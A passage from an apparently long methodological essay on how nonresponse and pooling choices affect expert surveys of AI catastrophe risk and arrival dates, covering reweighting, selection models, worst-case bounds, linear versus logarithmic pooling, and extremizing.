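Here *δ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected annual growth in their spending, *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *h* is the annual chance that everyone dies. With *δ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected 10% growth, the rate would be 11%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% annual chance of extinction, it would be 8%. Low long-term rates would therefore suggest that savers as a whole expect neither outcome soon.

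A bet on interest rates can also pay before the event. Someone who expects rapid growth or a catastrophe can bet that long-term rates will rise, and will profit as soon as other investors come to agree. Buyers of an extinction contract that pays only after the event can profit before then only by reselling it.

The main objection is that most savers may never have considered the question. A survey on AI attracts people interested in the subject, while a bond market also includes people who aren't, but someone who saves for retirement out of habit isn't making a forecast about AI. Low rates could mean that investors have examined the case for rapid change and rejected it, or that they haven't examined it. The few who have examined it would need a great deal of money to move a market this large, because a trader's influence on the price depends on wealth, as it does in prediction markets.

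Interest rates also change for many other reasons, including government borrowing and central bank policy. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push rates up without anyone expecting explosive growth. AI could also lower rates if workers who fear losing their jobs to it save more, so rates might stay the same even when people have strong expectations about AI, because the effects offset each other.

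## Can missing answers be corrected for after the survey?

Survey organisers can try to estimate missing answers from other information they may have, such as which group each nonrespondent belonged to or how people answered when they replied only after several reminders. Every such correction depends on an assumption about how nonrespondents resemble the people who replied. Most of these assumptions fail if people's opinions about AI affect whether they reply.

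### Reweighting the 2012–2013 survey

The survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* shows how far a simple correction can move a risk estimate. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited four groups of people to take part. They asked respondents to assume that machines would someday do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate the chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe.

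| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean chance of catastrophe | Invited people per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% | 2.0 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 24% | 1.5 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 6% | 9.6 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% | 3.4 |

The two most worried groups were also the likeliest to reply. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted their conferences, so these people knew who was asking. If every respondent counts equally, the mean is

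(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 170 = 17%

The paper prints 18%. Rounding can't explain the difference, so perhaps a few people skipped the question.

To correct for the uneven reply rates, each group can count in proportion to the number of people invited:

(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) / 549 = 12%

This is the simplest form of weighting. Each Greek respondent counts as 9.6 people and each AGI conference attendee as 1.5. The same weights move the mean date for a 50% chance of human-level machines by only six years, from 2081 to 2087, because the four groups disagreed less about dates than about risk.

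The correction makes the estimate less precise. The 26 Greek respondents now have 46% of the weight, so a few unusual answers from them could shift the result. If answers vary about equally within each group, the 170 weighted answers are only as informative as 97 unweighted ones.

Weighting also requires deciding whom the figure should represent. The 12% describes the 549 people on the invitation list, a mixture that represents AI research poorly. If the target were only the Greek association and the most-cited authors, who mostly do technical work, the weighted mean would be about 7%.

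### Who answers for Hubert Dreyfus?

The 12% is correct only if, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to fill in a questionnaire he considered biased. He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that the survey was a waste of time. Weighting in effect gives him the average answer of the 43 attendees who replied, which was 18%.

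Müller and Bostrom had expected such refusals. Their letter to the most-cited authors asked them to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". To find out what the nonrespondents thought, they randomly chose 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three of the 28 did.

Of these three, the two most-cited authors expected human-level machines earlier than their group's median, and the philosophy attendee expected them later. Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was very small.

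Three replies are too few to rule out a difference between respondents and nonrespondents. If 70% of the nonrespondents expected human-level machines later than their group's median, there would still be about a 22% chance that at most one of three would say so. The three also answered only when pressed, and the concern is mainly about people like the other 25, who, like Dreyfus, still did not take part.

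The check left out the Greek association because Müller and Bostrom had contacted its members through a mailing list and couldn't tell who had replied. That group had the lowest reply rate and matters most to the weighted estimate. Müller and Bostrom also compared only arrival dates. Nobody knows what the three late respondents said about catastrophe, so the check provides no evidence on whether 12% or 17% is closer to the truth.

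### Weighting on many traits at once

Organisers often know several traits of the people they invited and can use these to estimate each person's probability of responding. They can then give more weight to respondents whose probability was low, a method called inverse-probability weighting.

Bao, Wu and colleagues used it in a survey outside computer science, reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026). They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate research ideas that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 took part. They knew each invited scientist's field, yearly publications, yearly citations, years since first publishing, and share of earlier papers involving AI.

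Within each field, they fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the log-odds of replying from a weighted sum of the traits. They included squares and products of the traits, so that the effect of seniority, for instance, could level off or depend on citations. The model gave everyone a predicted propensity, *p̂*, and each respondent received the weight

overall response rate / *p̂*

If the overall response rate is 15%, a respondent whose predicted chance of responding was 5% counts as three responses, and one whose chance was 30% counts as half a response.

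A respondent whose predicted chance of responding was 0.1% would count 150 times, so one person could dominate the result. Bao and colleagues therefore treated any prediction below 2% as 2% and capped the largest 1% of weights. Such limits make an estimate steadier but leave part of the imbalance uncorrected.

Weighting barely changed the findings. However, those findings were relationships, such as how much more willing scientists were to adopt an idea they thought likely to be true. Relationships like this can stay the same even if the estimate of average opinion is badly wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how weighting would affect an average estimate of AI risk.

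Raking needs less information because organisers only have to know how common each trait is in the population, not anything about individual nonrespondents. In the 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues, 58% of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association. Students made up 35% of respondents and 53% of members.

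To rake these answers, an organiser would first multiply the weight of each American respondent by 35/58, or 0.60, and everyone else's by 65/42, or 1.55, so that the locations matched. The organiser would then increase the students' weights until they made up 53% of the total weight, which would make the locations slightly wrong again. Repeating the two steps a few times usually makes both traits match.

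Michael and colleagues considered statistical correction but decided against it for three reasons. First, they had no reliable figures on their target population, people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in three years, and the association's membership was only a rough substitute. Second, some groups had too few respondents. India accounted for 5% of members but only 1% of respondents, so about three people would have had to represent all the researchers there. Third, those few might have differed from other researchers in India, in which case weighting would have magnified the error.

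The weights might not have mattered much for the question of whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Overall, 36% of respondents agreed that it could. Women agreed more often (46%), but their share of respondents was already about the same as their share of the association. Michael and colleagues found that 53% agreed among people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority, who made up 26% of respondents. If that group's true share of the field were 40%, the overall figure would rise only to about 39%.

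### When weighting makes the error worse

Both methods assume that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to reply, whatever their opinions. If that assumption is false, weighting can move an estimate away from the truth, as in this invented population of 1,000 researchers:

| Sector | Researchers | Share concerned about AI risk | Reply rate, concerned | Reply rate, others | Respondents | Share of respondents concerned |
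|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 600 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 120 | 20% |
| Industry | 400 | 10% | 30% | 5% | 30 | 40% |

In the whole population, 16% are concerned, compared with 24% of the 150 respondents. Industry researchers are under-represented among the respondents, so an organiser would give their answers more weight. This raises the estimate to 28%, further from the true figure, because the few industry researchers who replied were unusually worried for their sector.

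Real surveys can have this problem. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines a Norwegian survey from April and May 2020 about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. The national statistics agency drew a random sample of adults, and 47.4% of those invited online completed the questionnaire. Government records gave the researchers the earnings and employment of everyone in the sample, including those who did not respond.

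Respondents differed substantially from nonrespondents in earnings and employment. Adjusting for many traits did little to close the gap, and some widely used weighting methods widened it. If weighting can fail in a well-run survey of employment, where traits such as age should be informative, it could easily fail in a survey of opinions about extinction, because a researcher's sector and citation count barely predict those opinions.

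### Late replies

Organisers who know nothing about the nonrespondents can still check whether late answers differ from early ones, for which they need only the date of each answer. Late respondents may resemble people who never reply, because someone who replies only after a fourth reminder would have been a nonrespondent if the organiser had stopped at three.

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, reminders roughly doubled the response rate to 17%, so about half the answers came late. Suppose the early respondents had put the risk at 18% on average and the late ones at 14%, for an overall mean of 16%. If the people who never replied resembled the late respondents, the mean for everyone invited would be about 14.3%.

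This calculation uses the answers of about 8.5% of invitees to represent the 83% who did not respond. The two groups may have little in common. Reminders prompt answers from people who were busy or forgot, but people who think surveys about AI risk are nonsense may ignore every email.

In the Norwegian survey, Dutz and colleagues distinguish passive nonrespondents, who never saw the invitation but might have accepted it, from active ones, who saw it and declined because the reward was too low. Reminders and payments changed the mix of respondents in opposite directions. The two kinds of nonrespondent seem to have differed from the respondents in opposite ways, so an organiser who used late respondents to represent both would have misjudged one of them.

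### Chasing a random few

An organiser could instead choose a small random sample of nonrespondents and spend whatever it takes to get their answers, through phone calls, personal introductions or large payments. Because the sample is random, its members can represent all the nonrespondents. The population's share is then

(response rate × respondents' share) + (nonresponse rate × share in the follow-up)

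Suppose 15% of researchers answer a survey, and 38% of them put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. The organiser then follows up with 200 nonrespondents and gets answers from 160, of whom 40 (25%) put the risk that high. Weighting the two results by the shares of researchers who did and didn't answer the original survey gives a corrected figure of 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 27%.

The 40 people who still refuse leave some doubt. The share in the follow-up would be 20% if none of them would have put the risk that high, and 40% if all of them would have. The corrected figure would then lie between 23% and 40%, give or take several points because the follow-up sample is small. Paying $500 to each of the 160 would cost $80,000. The 2023 AI Impacts survey offered its 2,778 participants $50 each, or up to $139,000 in total.

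This method works well only if nearly everyone in the small sample answers. Müller and Bostrom's check used the same design, but only 11% of the people they pressed replied. A follow-up that only some people answer can even be misleading. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), which advises researchers on running field experiments, used to say that raising the response rate in a subsample and giving it more weight would reduce bias. It changed this advice, citing the Norwegian survey, in which the people brought in by larger rewards were even less like the nonrespondents than the people who would have answered anyway.

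### Payments as a test

Randomly varying the payment can reveal whether opinions affect who replies, even when no record contains those opinions. If an organiser offers a larger reward to a random half of the list, the two halves start with the same mix of opinions, but the better-paid half should have a higher response rate. If opinions don't affect who replies, the two halves should still give the same average answer, apart from chance. A clear difference is evidence that opinions do affect who replies.

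In the Norwegian survey, the agency randomly assigned people a chance of between 0% and 10% of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The response rate was 45.7% without a reward and about 51.7% with a 7% or 10% chance of winning. Even with that small rise, Dutz and colleagues found significant differences between the groups' answers, which persisted after they adjusted for people's recorded traits.

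The test assumes that payment changes who answers without changing what they say. Dutz and colleagues could check this against government records. For example, 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits were correct, and accuracy barely varied with the reward. There is no record of what researchers really think about AI risk, so an organiser couldn't rule out that grateful participants had shifted their answers towards what they thought the organiser wanted to hear.

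If the two halves gave the same answers, that wouldn't show the survey was unbiased, because the test covers only people whose decision to take part depends on the reward. It would miss people who refuse on principle and wouldn't change their minds for $100, as well as anyone who never opened the email. The test also needs many more respondents than AI Impacts had in its 2023 payment pilot.

### Selection models

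If a survey offers people randomly assigned payments to take part, a selection model can use the results to estimate what everyone would have answered. The model ranks people by their reluctance to take part, assumes that answers change with reluctance in some regular way, and extends that pattern to people whom no payment persuaded. This method requires something that affects whether people reply but not what they answer, which a random payment can provide.

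Suppose 15% of researchers reply without payment and put the risk at 16% on average. With payment, 25% reply and the mean is 15%. If payment put nobody off, the extra 10% of researchers must have given an average of

(25 × 15 − 15 × 16) / 10 = 13.5%

The remaining 75% didn't reply even when offered money. If they resemble the people who replied only when offered payment, the mean probability for all researchers is 13.9%. If answers instead fall in a straight line as reluctance to reply rises, the mean is 7.5%. The data fit both assumptions equally well, although the straight line can't be exactly right, because it implies that the most reluctant eighth of researchers would give probabilities below zero.

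The straight-line assumption also magnifies small errors, so a one-point error in the gap between the paid and unpaid groups changes the final estimate by 8.5 points. If AI Impacts had run such an experiment by splitting its 2023 list in half, and had obtained these response rates, chance alone could easily have shifted the gap by 1.5 points and the final estimate by about 13.

Dutz and colleagues tried several existing selection models on the Norwegian data and compared the results with the government records. The models gave either ranges too wide to be informative or estimates far from the truth. Even some assumptions that had seemed weak led to badly wrong conclusions. One likely reason is that a single scale of reluctance can't describe both people who declined the invitation and people who never saw it.

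The researchers therefore built a model that treats the two kinds of nonrespondent separately. It uses the random rewards to learn about people who declined and the timing of reminders to learn about people who hadn't noticed the survey. Its results were more precise and closer to the records. An AI survey could use the same design, but nearly half the Norwegian sample replied. With a response rate of 15%, the model would have to extrapolate to a much larger share of people who didn't reply.

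### Bounds that assume nothing

An organiser can instead report the full range of results consistent with the answers received. The economist Manski and colleagues developed these worst-case bounds.

Suppose 15% of researchers reply to a survey, and 38% of those who reply put the risk at 10% or more. That 38% makes up 0.15 × 38%, or 5.7%, of all the researchers surveyed. The true share is 5.7% if no nonrespondent agrees with them, and 5.7% + 85%, or 90.7%, if every nonrespondent does. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the share is between about 6% and 91%.

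The gap between the bounds always equals the nonresponse rate, here 85 points, so inviting more people narrows it only if a larger fraction reply. Means have similar bounds. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the mean probability of catastrophe among all 549 people invited could be anywhere from 5% to 74%.

The ends of the range require extreme differences in response rates. The true share could be 6% only if every researcher who puts the risk at 10% or more replied, compared with only about 10% of the others. It could be 91% only if every researcher who puts the risk below 10% replied, compared with 6% of the others. Few people would believe either, so it makes sense to rule out the most extreme cases and state that assumption openly.

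One way is to assume a limit on how much the two groups' reply rates differ. The odds among respondents are 38 to 62, or 0.61. If neither group was more than *k* times as likely to reply as the other, the population odds lie between 0.61/*k* and 0.61 × *k*.

| Largest allowed ratio between reply rates (*k*) | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 55% |
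| 3 | 17% | 65% |
| 5 | 11% | 75% |
| No limit | 6% | 91% |

The data can't show which row to use. Christiano's estimate corresponds to the first row. The roughly 2.4-fold difference in willingness to join LEAP between experts with and without ties to effective altruism would give a range of 20% to 60%. The table lets readers who disagree about *k* see how much their disagreement matters.

If concerned researchers were at least as likely to reply as others, the highest possible share falls to 38%, and a twofold limit gives a range of 23% to 38%. But concerned researchers may have been less likely to reply. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to answer, and those who did answer were more worried than average. Dutz and colleagues also tested bounds that assumed a direction, and some of those bounds excluded the true value.

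### What AI surveys have tried

Few surveys of opinion about AI's future have applied any of these corrections. The clearest example is LEAP, whose organisers gave under-represented groups more weight. Michael and colleagues published the imbalances they knew about but did not weight the answers, and Müller and Bostrom did little more than press their 28 nonrespondents for answers. According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias.

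AI Impacts has collected more evidence than most but doesn't appear to have used it to adjust its published figures. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *2022 AI expert survey results*, someone involved in the 2022 round wrote that they had no data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it. Another commenter suggested gathering demographic details about nonrespondents and checking whether the traits that affected participation also predicted people's answers. AI Impacts made a comparison of this kind in its 2023 round. A commenter on Grace's summary of that round still asked for weighted results, but expected the weights to have only small effects.

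Economics papers also often leave nonresponse uncorrected. Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey-based papers published in five leading economics journals between 2015 and August 2020. Nearly half didn't discuss nonresponse bias. Where researchers had collected their own data, only 16% of papers used weights, even though the average nonresponse rate in such surveys was 50%.

AI Impacts could already fit a rough propensity model to the traits it looked up for samples of respondents and nonrespondents in 2023, and publish weighted figures beside the originals. To learn whether opinions themselves affect who replies, it would need to plan an experiment with randomised payments, or an intensive follow-up of nonrespondents, before sending the next invitation.

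## How do pooling rules and extremizing change the effect of selection?

Organisers can change a published figure by combining the same answers differently. Some forecasters also push the combined figure towards 0% or 100%, because they think averages are too cautious. Both steps affect how much the absence of people who didn't answer distorts the result, and sometimes in which direction, but neither supplies those people's views.

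### Two ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If person *i* gives an event the probability *pᵢ* and has the weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, then

linear pool = Σ*wᵢpᵢ*

The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

log-odds(logarithmic pool) = Σ*wᵢ* × log-odds(*pᵢ*)

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is found by multiplying *n* people's odds together and taking the *n*th root, so it is also called the geometric mean of odds. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%. The linear pool is 25.5%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, with a geometric mean of about 1 to 10, so the logarithmic pool is about 9%.

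*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed the pooling rules statisticians had proposed, both for groups that want to reach a consensus and for outsiders who want to use experts' opinions. These aims can call for different rules. An organiser reporting what researchers believe needs a fair description of their answers, whereas a government preparing for a catastrophe needs the best available guess.

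The linear pool gives the same total risk whether an organiser pools the outcomes separately or groups them first, but the logarithmic pool can give different totals. Suppose one expert gives 1% to extinction and 9% to a permanent loss of human control, and another gives 9% and 1%. Both put the total risk at 10%. The linear pool gives each disaster 5%, which adds up to 10%. To apply the logarithmic pool to all three outcomes (the two disasters and neither), an organiser takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This puts the total risk at 6.25%. If the organiser had asked only about the total, the logarithmic pool would have given 10%.

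*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a proof that the linear pool is the only pooling rule that both returns the shared answer whenever everyone agrees and bases its probability for an event only on the probabilities people gave that event.

The logarithmic pool handles shared new evidence better than the linear pool. Suppose the experts who said 1% and 50% learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Their estimates rise to about 9% and 91%. The logarithmic pool rises from 9% to 50%, whether the organiser pools the new estimates or applies the evidence directly to the old pool. The linear pool gives 50% if the organiser pools the new estimates, but 77% if the organiser applies the evidence to the old pool of 25.5%.

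Supporters of the linear pool reasonably reply that this evidence is a reason to put more trust in the expert who said 50%, because that expert considered it about five times as likely to turn up as the other expert did. If the organiser gives that expert five times the weight, the linear pool of the new estimates is also 77%.

A single answer of 0% also makes the whole logarithmic pool 0%, because the pool multiplies odds together and zero odds make the product zero. One answer of 100% likewise makes it 100%, and if a group contains both, the pool is undefined. The headline estimate from a survey of 2,000 people could therefore depend on whether one person who would answer 0% chose to take part.

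Organisers can keep 0% answers from forcing the pooled estimate to zero by replacing them with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. If a tenth of respondents say 0%, replacing their answers with 0.001% instead of 0.1% lowers the pooled odds by 37%.

### A dispute among forecasters

In 2021, Jaime Sevilla began a long debate on the Effective Altruism Forum by recommending the geometric mean of odds (the logarithmic pool) as the default way to combine forecasts. One of the main arguments for it was that the linear pool hardly responds to very low estimates. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters say 1% and 10%, which gives a linear pool of 5.5%. If the lower estimate falls to 0.1%, the linear pool only falls to 5.05%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. If the forecaster who said 0.1% has good evidence, the linear pool discards most of it.

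The opposing post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which expert to trust. If one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be, the chance of the event is 5.5%, which is the linear pool of the two estimates. That is the right figure for deciding whether to pay for a precaution, and lowering the 1% estimate further should hardly change it.

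The choice therefore depends on why people disagree. If they reason from rival theories, only one of which can be correct, the linear pool makes sense. If each has weighed everything they know but has different evidence, the logarithmic pool makes more sense. Disagreement about AI catastrophe seems to involve both, since researchers differ about basic assumptions as well as the evidence.

### The same absences under each rule

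In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, in which those with middling estimates rarely replied, the pooling rule determines whether nonresponse makes researchers look more or less worried. The linear pool, which is the mean, rises from 12.3% for the whole group to 14.2% for the 110 respondents, while the logarithmic pool falls from 5.8% to 4.3%.

This happens because the two scales measure distance differently. In percentage points, the people who say 60% are so far above the group's mean that they outweigh three times as many people at 1%. In log-odds, the people who say 60% are 3.2 units above the group's average and those who say 1% are 1.8 units below it, so three people at 1% outweigh one at 60%. When people with middle answers drop out, the linear pool therefore moves towards the high answers and the logarithmic pool towards the low ones.

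Other patterns of absence affect both rules in the same direction, but by different amounts.

| Who is missing | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.3% | 5.8% |
| Most people who say 5% or 20% | 14.2% | 4.3% |
| Everyone who says 1% | 17.1% | 11.7% |
| Everyone who says 60% | 7.0% | 4.1% |

If the sceptics refuse to answer, the logarithmic pool's estimate doubles, while the linear pool's rises by about 40%. If the most worried people refuse, the linear estimate falls more than the logarithmic one. An organiser who suspects that sceptics are missing therefore has a reason to be wary of the logarithmic pool, because it depends heavily on their answers.

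Selection also distorts the logarithmic pool when worried people are more likely to reply. Suppose again that everyone who says 20% or more is three times as likely to take part as the rest. The linear pool rises to 20.2%, as the market price did. The logarithmic pool rises by fewer percentage points but nearly doubles, from 5.8% to 11.5%.

The covariance formula for nonresponse bias covers both rules. For the logarithmic pool, the answer *y* is the person's log-odds instead of their probability:

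bias in pooled log-odds ≈ Cov(*p*, log-odds) / *p̄*

Here *p* is a person's propensity to reply and *p̄* is its average. A survey can have no bias on the probability scale but a large bias on the log-odds scale, because the propensity to reply can be uncorrelated with people's probabilities but correlated with their log-odds.

### Pooling arrival dates

Grace and colleagues got their published dates by averaging respondents' probability curves, a method called linear pooling. Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data, published by AI Impacts, tested other choices.

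The logarithmic pool failed because a single probability of 0% or 100% overrides all the others. For nearly every year, many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Many respondents had also entered those values directly. At least half of those asked for the chance that all occupations would be fully automatable within ten years answered 0%.

Adamczewski avoided this problem by replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones. He found that the linear pool roughly matched a logarithmic pool that raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every one above 90% to 90%. This adjustment is severe, and it is odd for this survey because the questions specifically asked for the years by which people saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

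Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work either, because a few extremely late years dominate the average. That leaves the median, which conveniently gives the same curve whether an organiser takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
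| All occupations, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for a 50% chance of automating all occupations is Adamczewski's figure. The published one is 2116.)

Most of the shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the two questions, which Adamczewski treats as different wordings of one question. When he kept them separate, his methods gave 50% dates very similar to the published ones. The pooling rule matters more towards the ends of the curve. The combined 80% date of 2103 is earlier than either linear-pool date, so combining the questions can't explain why it is so early. The median curve starts lower than the linear pool, rises more steeply and ends higher, which makes the group look more certain about when the change will come.

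The linear pool and the median also respond differently to absent doubters. If 22% of a group think that machines will never do every job, and everyone else is eventually certain that they will, the linear pool can never exceed 78%. If a third of the doubters don't reply, it can reach 84%, so it now gives a date by which the probability reaches 80%. The median eventually reaches 100% in both cases.

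The median has its own weakness, because a small difference in response rates can move it a long way when opinion is split. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who thought full automation of occupations almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain. Suppose 52% of researchers give it a 5% chance and 48% give it 95%. The median is 5%. If those who give it 95% are 1.2 times as likely to reply, they become the majority of respondents and the median jumps to 95%. The linear pool rises only from 48% to 52%.

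*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, used another rule that described each person's curve by two numbers, one for shape and one for scale, and took the median of each separately. This also produced a steeper curve than averaging probabilities. The paper attributes some of the steepness to the type of curve it used, the gamma distribution, and advises caution about its far end.

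Grace and colleagues also used the gamma distribution. It can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, while the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski switched to curves that passed through all three points, the pooled result hardly changed. Poor fits for some individuals therefore matter much less than the choice of pooling rule.

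Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the linear pool, but he is much more confident that organisers should publish the range of opinion. In his combined analysis, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. Publishing that range lets readers see how much the experts disagree, which they can't see from a single date, but it doesn't correct for selection.

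### Why make an average more extreme?

Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor *a*, usually above 1:

log-odds(new figure) = *a* × log-odds(pool)

Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 moves a pooled estimate of 60% to 65%, and one of 10% to 3.6%. Only estimates of 0%, 50% and 100% stay the same.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give random error as one reason extremizing can improve a forecast. Someone who means to say 2% can be at most 2 points too low but up to 98 points too high, so errors tend to pull the average towards 50%. Suppose the right answer is 5%, and half of a group err upwards by one unit of log-odds while the other half err downwards by the same amount. Their answers are 12.5% and 1.9%, with a mean of 7.2%. The median avoids this problem, and arguably so does the logarithmic pool, which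 is 5% in this case.

The other reason, which applies to every kind of pool, is that forecasters know they are missing evidence that others have, so each stays cautious. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes an example from Baron and colleagues in which every forecaster says 60% but each has different information. Someone who had all that information should be much more confident than 60%.

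Suppose each forecaster started at 50%, saw one independent piece of evidence, and is now at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. Five such pieces of evidence give odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%, and ten pieces give 98%. In this ideal case, the right extremizing factor is the number of forecasters. If all ten forecasters saw the same piece of evidence, the right answer is still 60% and the factor is 1.

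Real groups fall somewhere in between. For *k* equally well-informed experts whose evidence has a correlation of *ρ*, the model by Lichtendahl and colleagues multiplies the pooled evidence by

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

In a large group this is close to 1/*ρ*. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore suits a large group whose members' evidence has a correlation of about two-thirds. (The model measures evidence on its own scale, so the match with log-odds is only rough.)

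Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. In another of their examples, two forecasters estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and both start out treating all default rates as equally plausible. One has seen two past loans that both defaulted, and says 75%. The other has seen one of those loans and a third that didn't default, and says 50%. The average is 62.5%. Between them, they have seen two defaults in three loans, for which the same method gives 60%. The average is too high because it counts one default twice.

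Neyman and Roughgarden looked for an extremizing factor that works reasonably well even in the worst case. They assume that each extra expert's information adds less when more is already known, which rules out cases where two clues are useful only together. If the organiser knows what everyone believed before seeing any evidence, the best guarantee they found comes from multiplying the average's distance from that starting point by a factor that approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows.

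With five experts, the theorem guarantees that a plain average achieves at least 34% of the improvement that someone with all the information could make, and that the extremized average achieves at least 41%. With 1,000 experts, the guarantees fall to about 0.2% and 0.3%. The actual improvement can be far larger, but the theorem guarantees little for a survey of thousands. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that no single extremizing factor can do well both when everyone has the same evidence and when everyone's evidence is independent.

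### Gains on resolved questions

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule that extremizes the average log-odds. In forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events, the rule was more accurate than several widely used alternatives.

Contributors to the forum debate scored similar rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They used the log score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes and for which lower is better. Giving every question a 36% chance, the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.652.

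| Rule | All forecasts equal | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by about 1.5 | 0.391 | 0.350 |

The logarithmic pool performed better than the linear pool, and extremizing improved it further. But giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the linear pool more than switching to the logarithmic pool did. Whose forecasts were counted and how recent they were mattered at least as much as the pooling formula.

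The contributors chose the factors of about 1.5 after seeing the outcomes, which makes the result look better than it should. In an earlier comparison on 847 of the site's questions, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 gave a worse log score than not extremizing.

The gains from different rules can also be small. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many rules on three sets of forecasts, including one about whether published social science findings would replicate. Most rules beat the simple mean and the median, but most performed similarly to one another.

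Several of those rules gave more weight to people who engaged more or explained their reasoning more fully. That may be sensible for questions about replication, but on AI risk it could increase the distortion from selection. In Bensinger's survey of specialists, people who gave high probabilities wrote many more of the substantive comments. Weighting by explanation length would have raised the pooled risk estimate, whether or not the people who wrote more were better informed.

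If most of the people who choose to answer are biased in the same direction, averaging more of their answers doesn't remove that bias. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging improved accuracy in geopolitical tournaments almost entirely by reducing noise, the random errors that differ from person to person. More complex methods also reduced bias and extracted more information.

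### Extremizing away from what?

Extremizing multiplies every difference in log-odds by the same factor, including any difference due to who took part. In the four-group example, a factor of 1.5 lowers the logarithmic pool from 5.8% to 1.5% for the whole group and from 4.3% to 1.0% for the respondents. The gap between them shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.5, but the whole group's figure rises from about 1.3 times the respondents' to about 1.6 times.

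If people who say 20% or more are three times as likely to respond, the extremized pool triples from 1.5% to 4.5%, while the ordinary logarithmic pool doubles.

Extremizing lowers a pooled estimate only when that estimate is below 50%, so it would not reliably correct for an over-representation of worried people. Before the event at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, which a factor of 1.5 would leave at about 51%. The same factor would lower the AI Impacts respondents' mean from 16.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these two groups of volunteers would grow from 34 to 43 points, with no new evidence about which group is closer to the truth.

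The fall also depends on treating 50% as the neutral starting point, which often makes no sense. Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. If forecasters say 30% on average, they have seen signs of rain. Extremizing away from 50% with a factor of 1.5 would lower the average to 22%, as if they had seen signs of a dry day. Extremizing away from 10% would raise it to 46%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) likewise argue for moving an average away from what people would expect without their individual evidence.

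To do this, an organiser measures log-odds from the starting point, *b*:

log-odds(new figure) = *b* + *a* × (log-odds(pool) − *b*)

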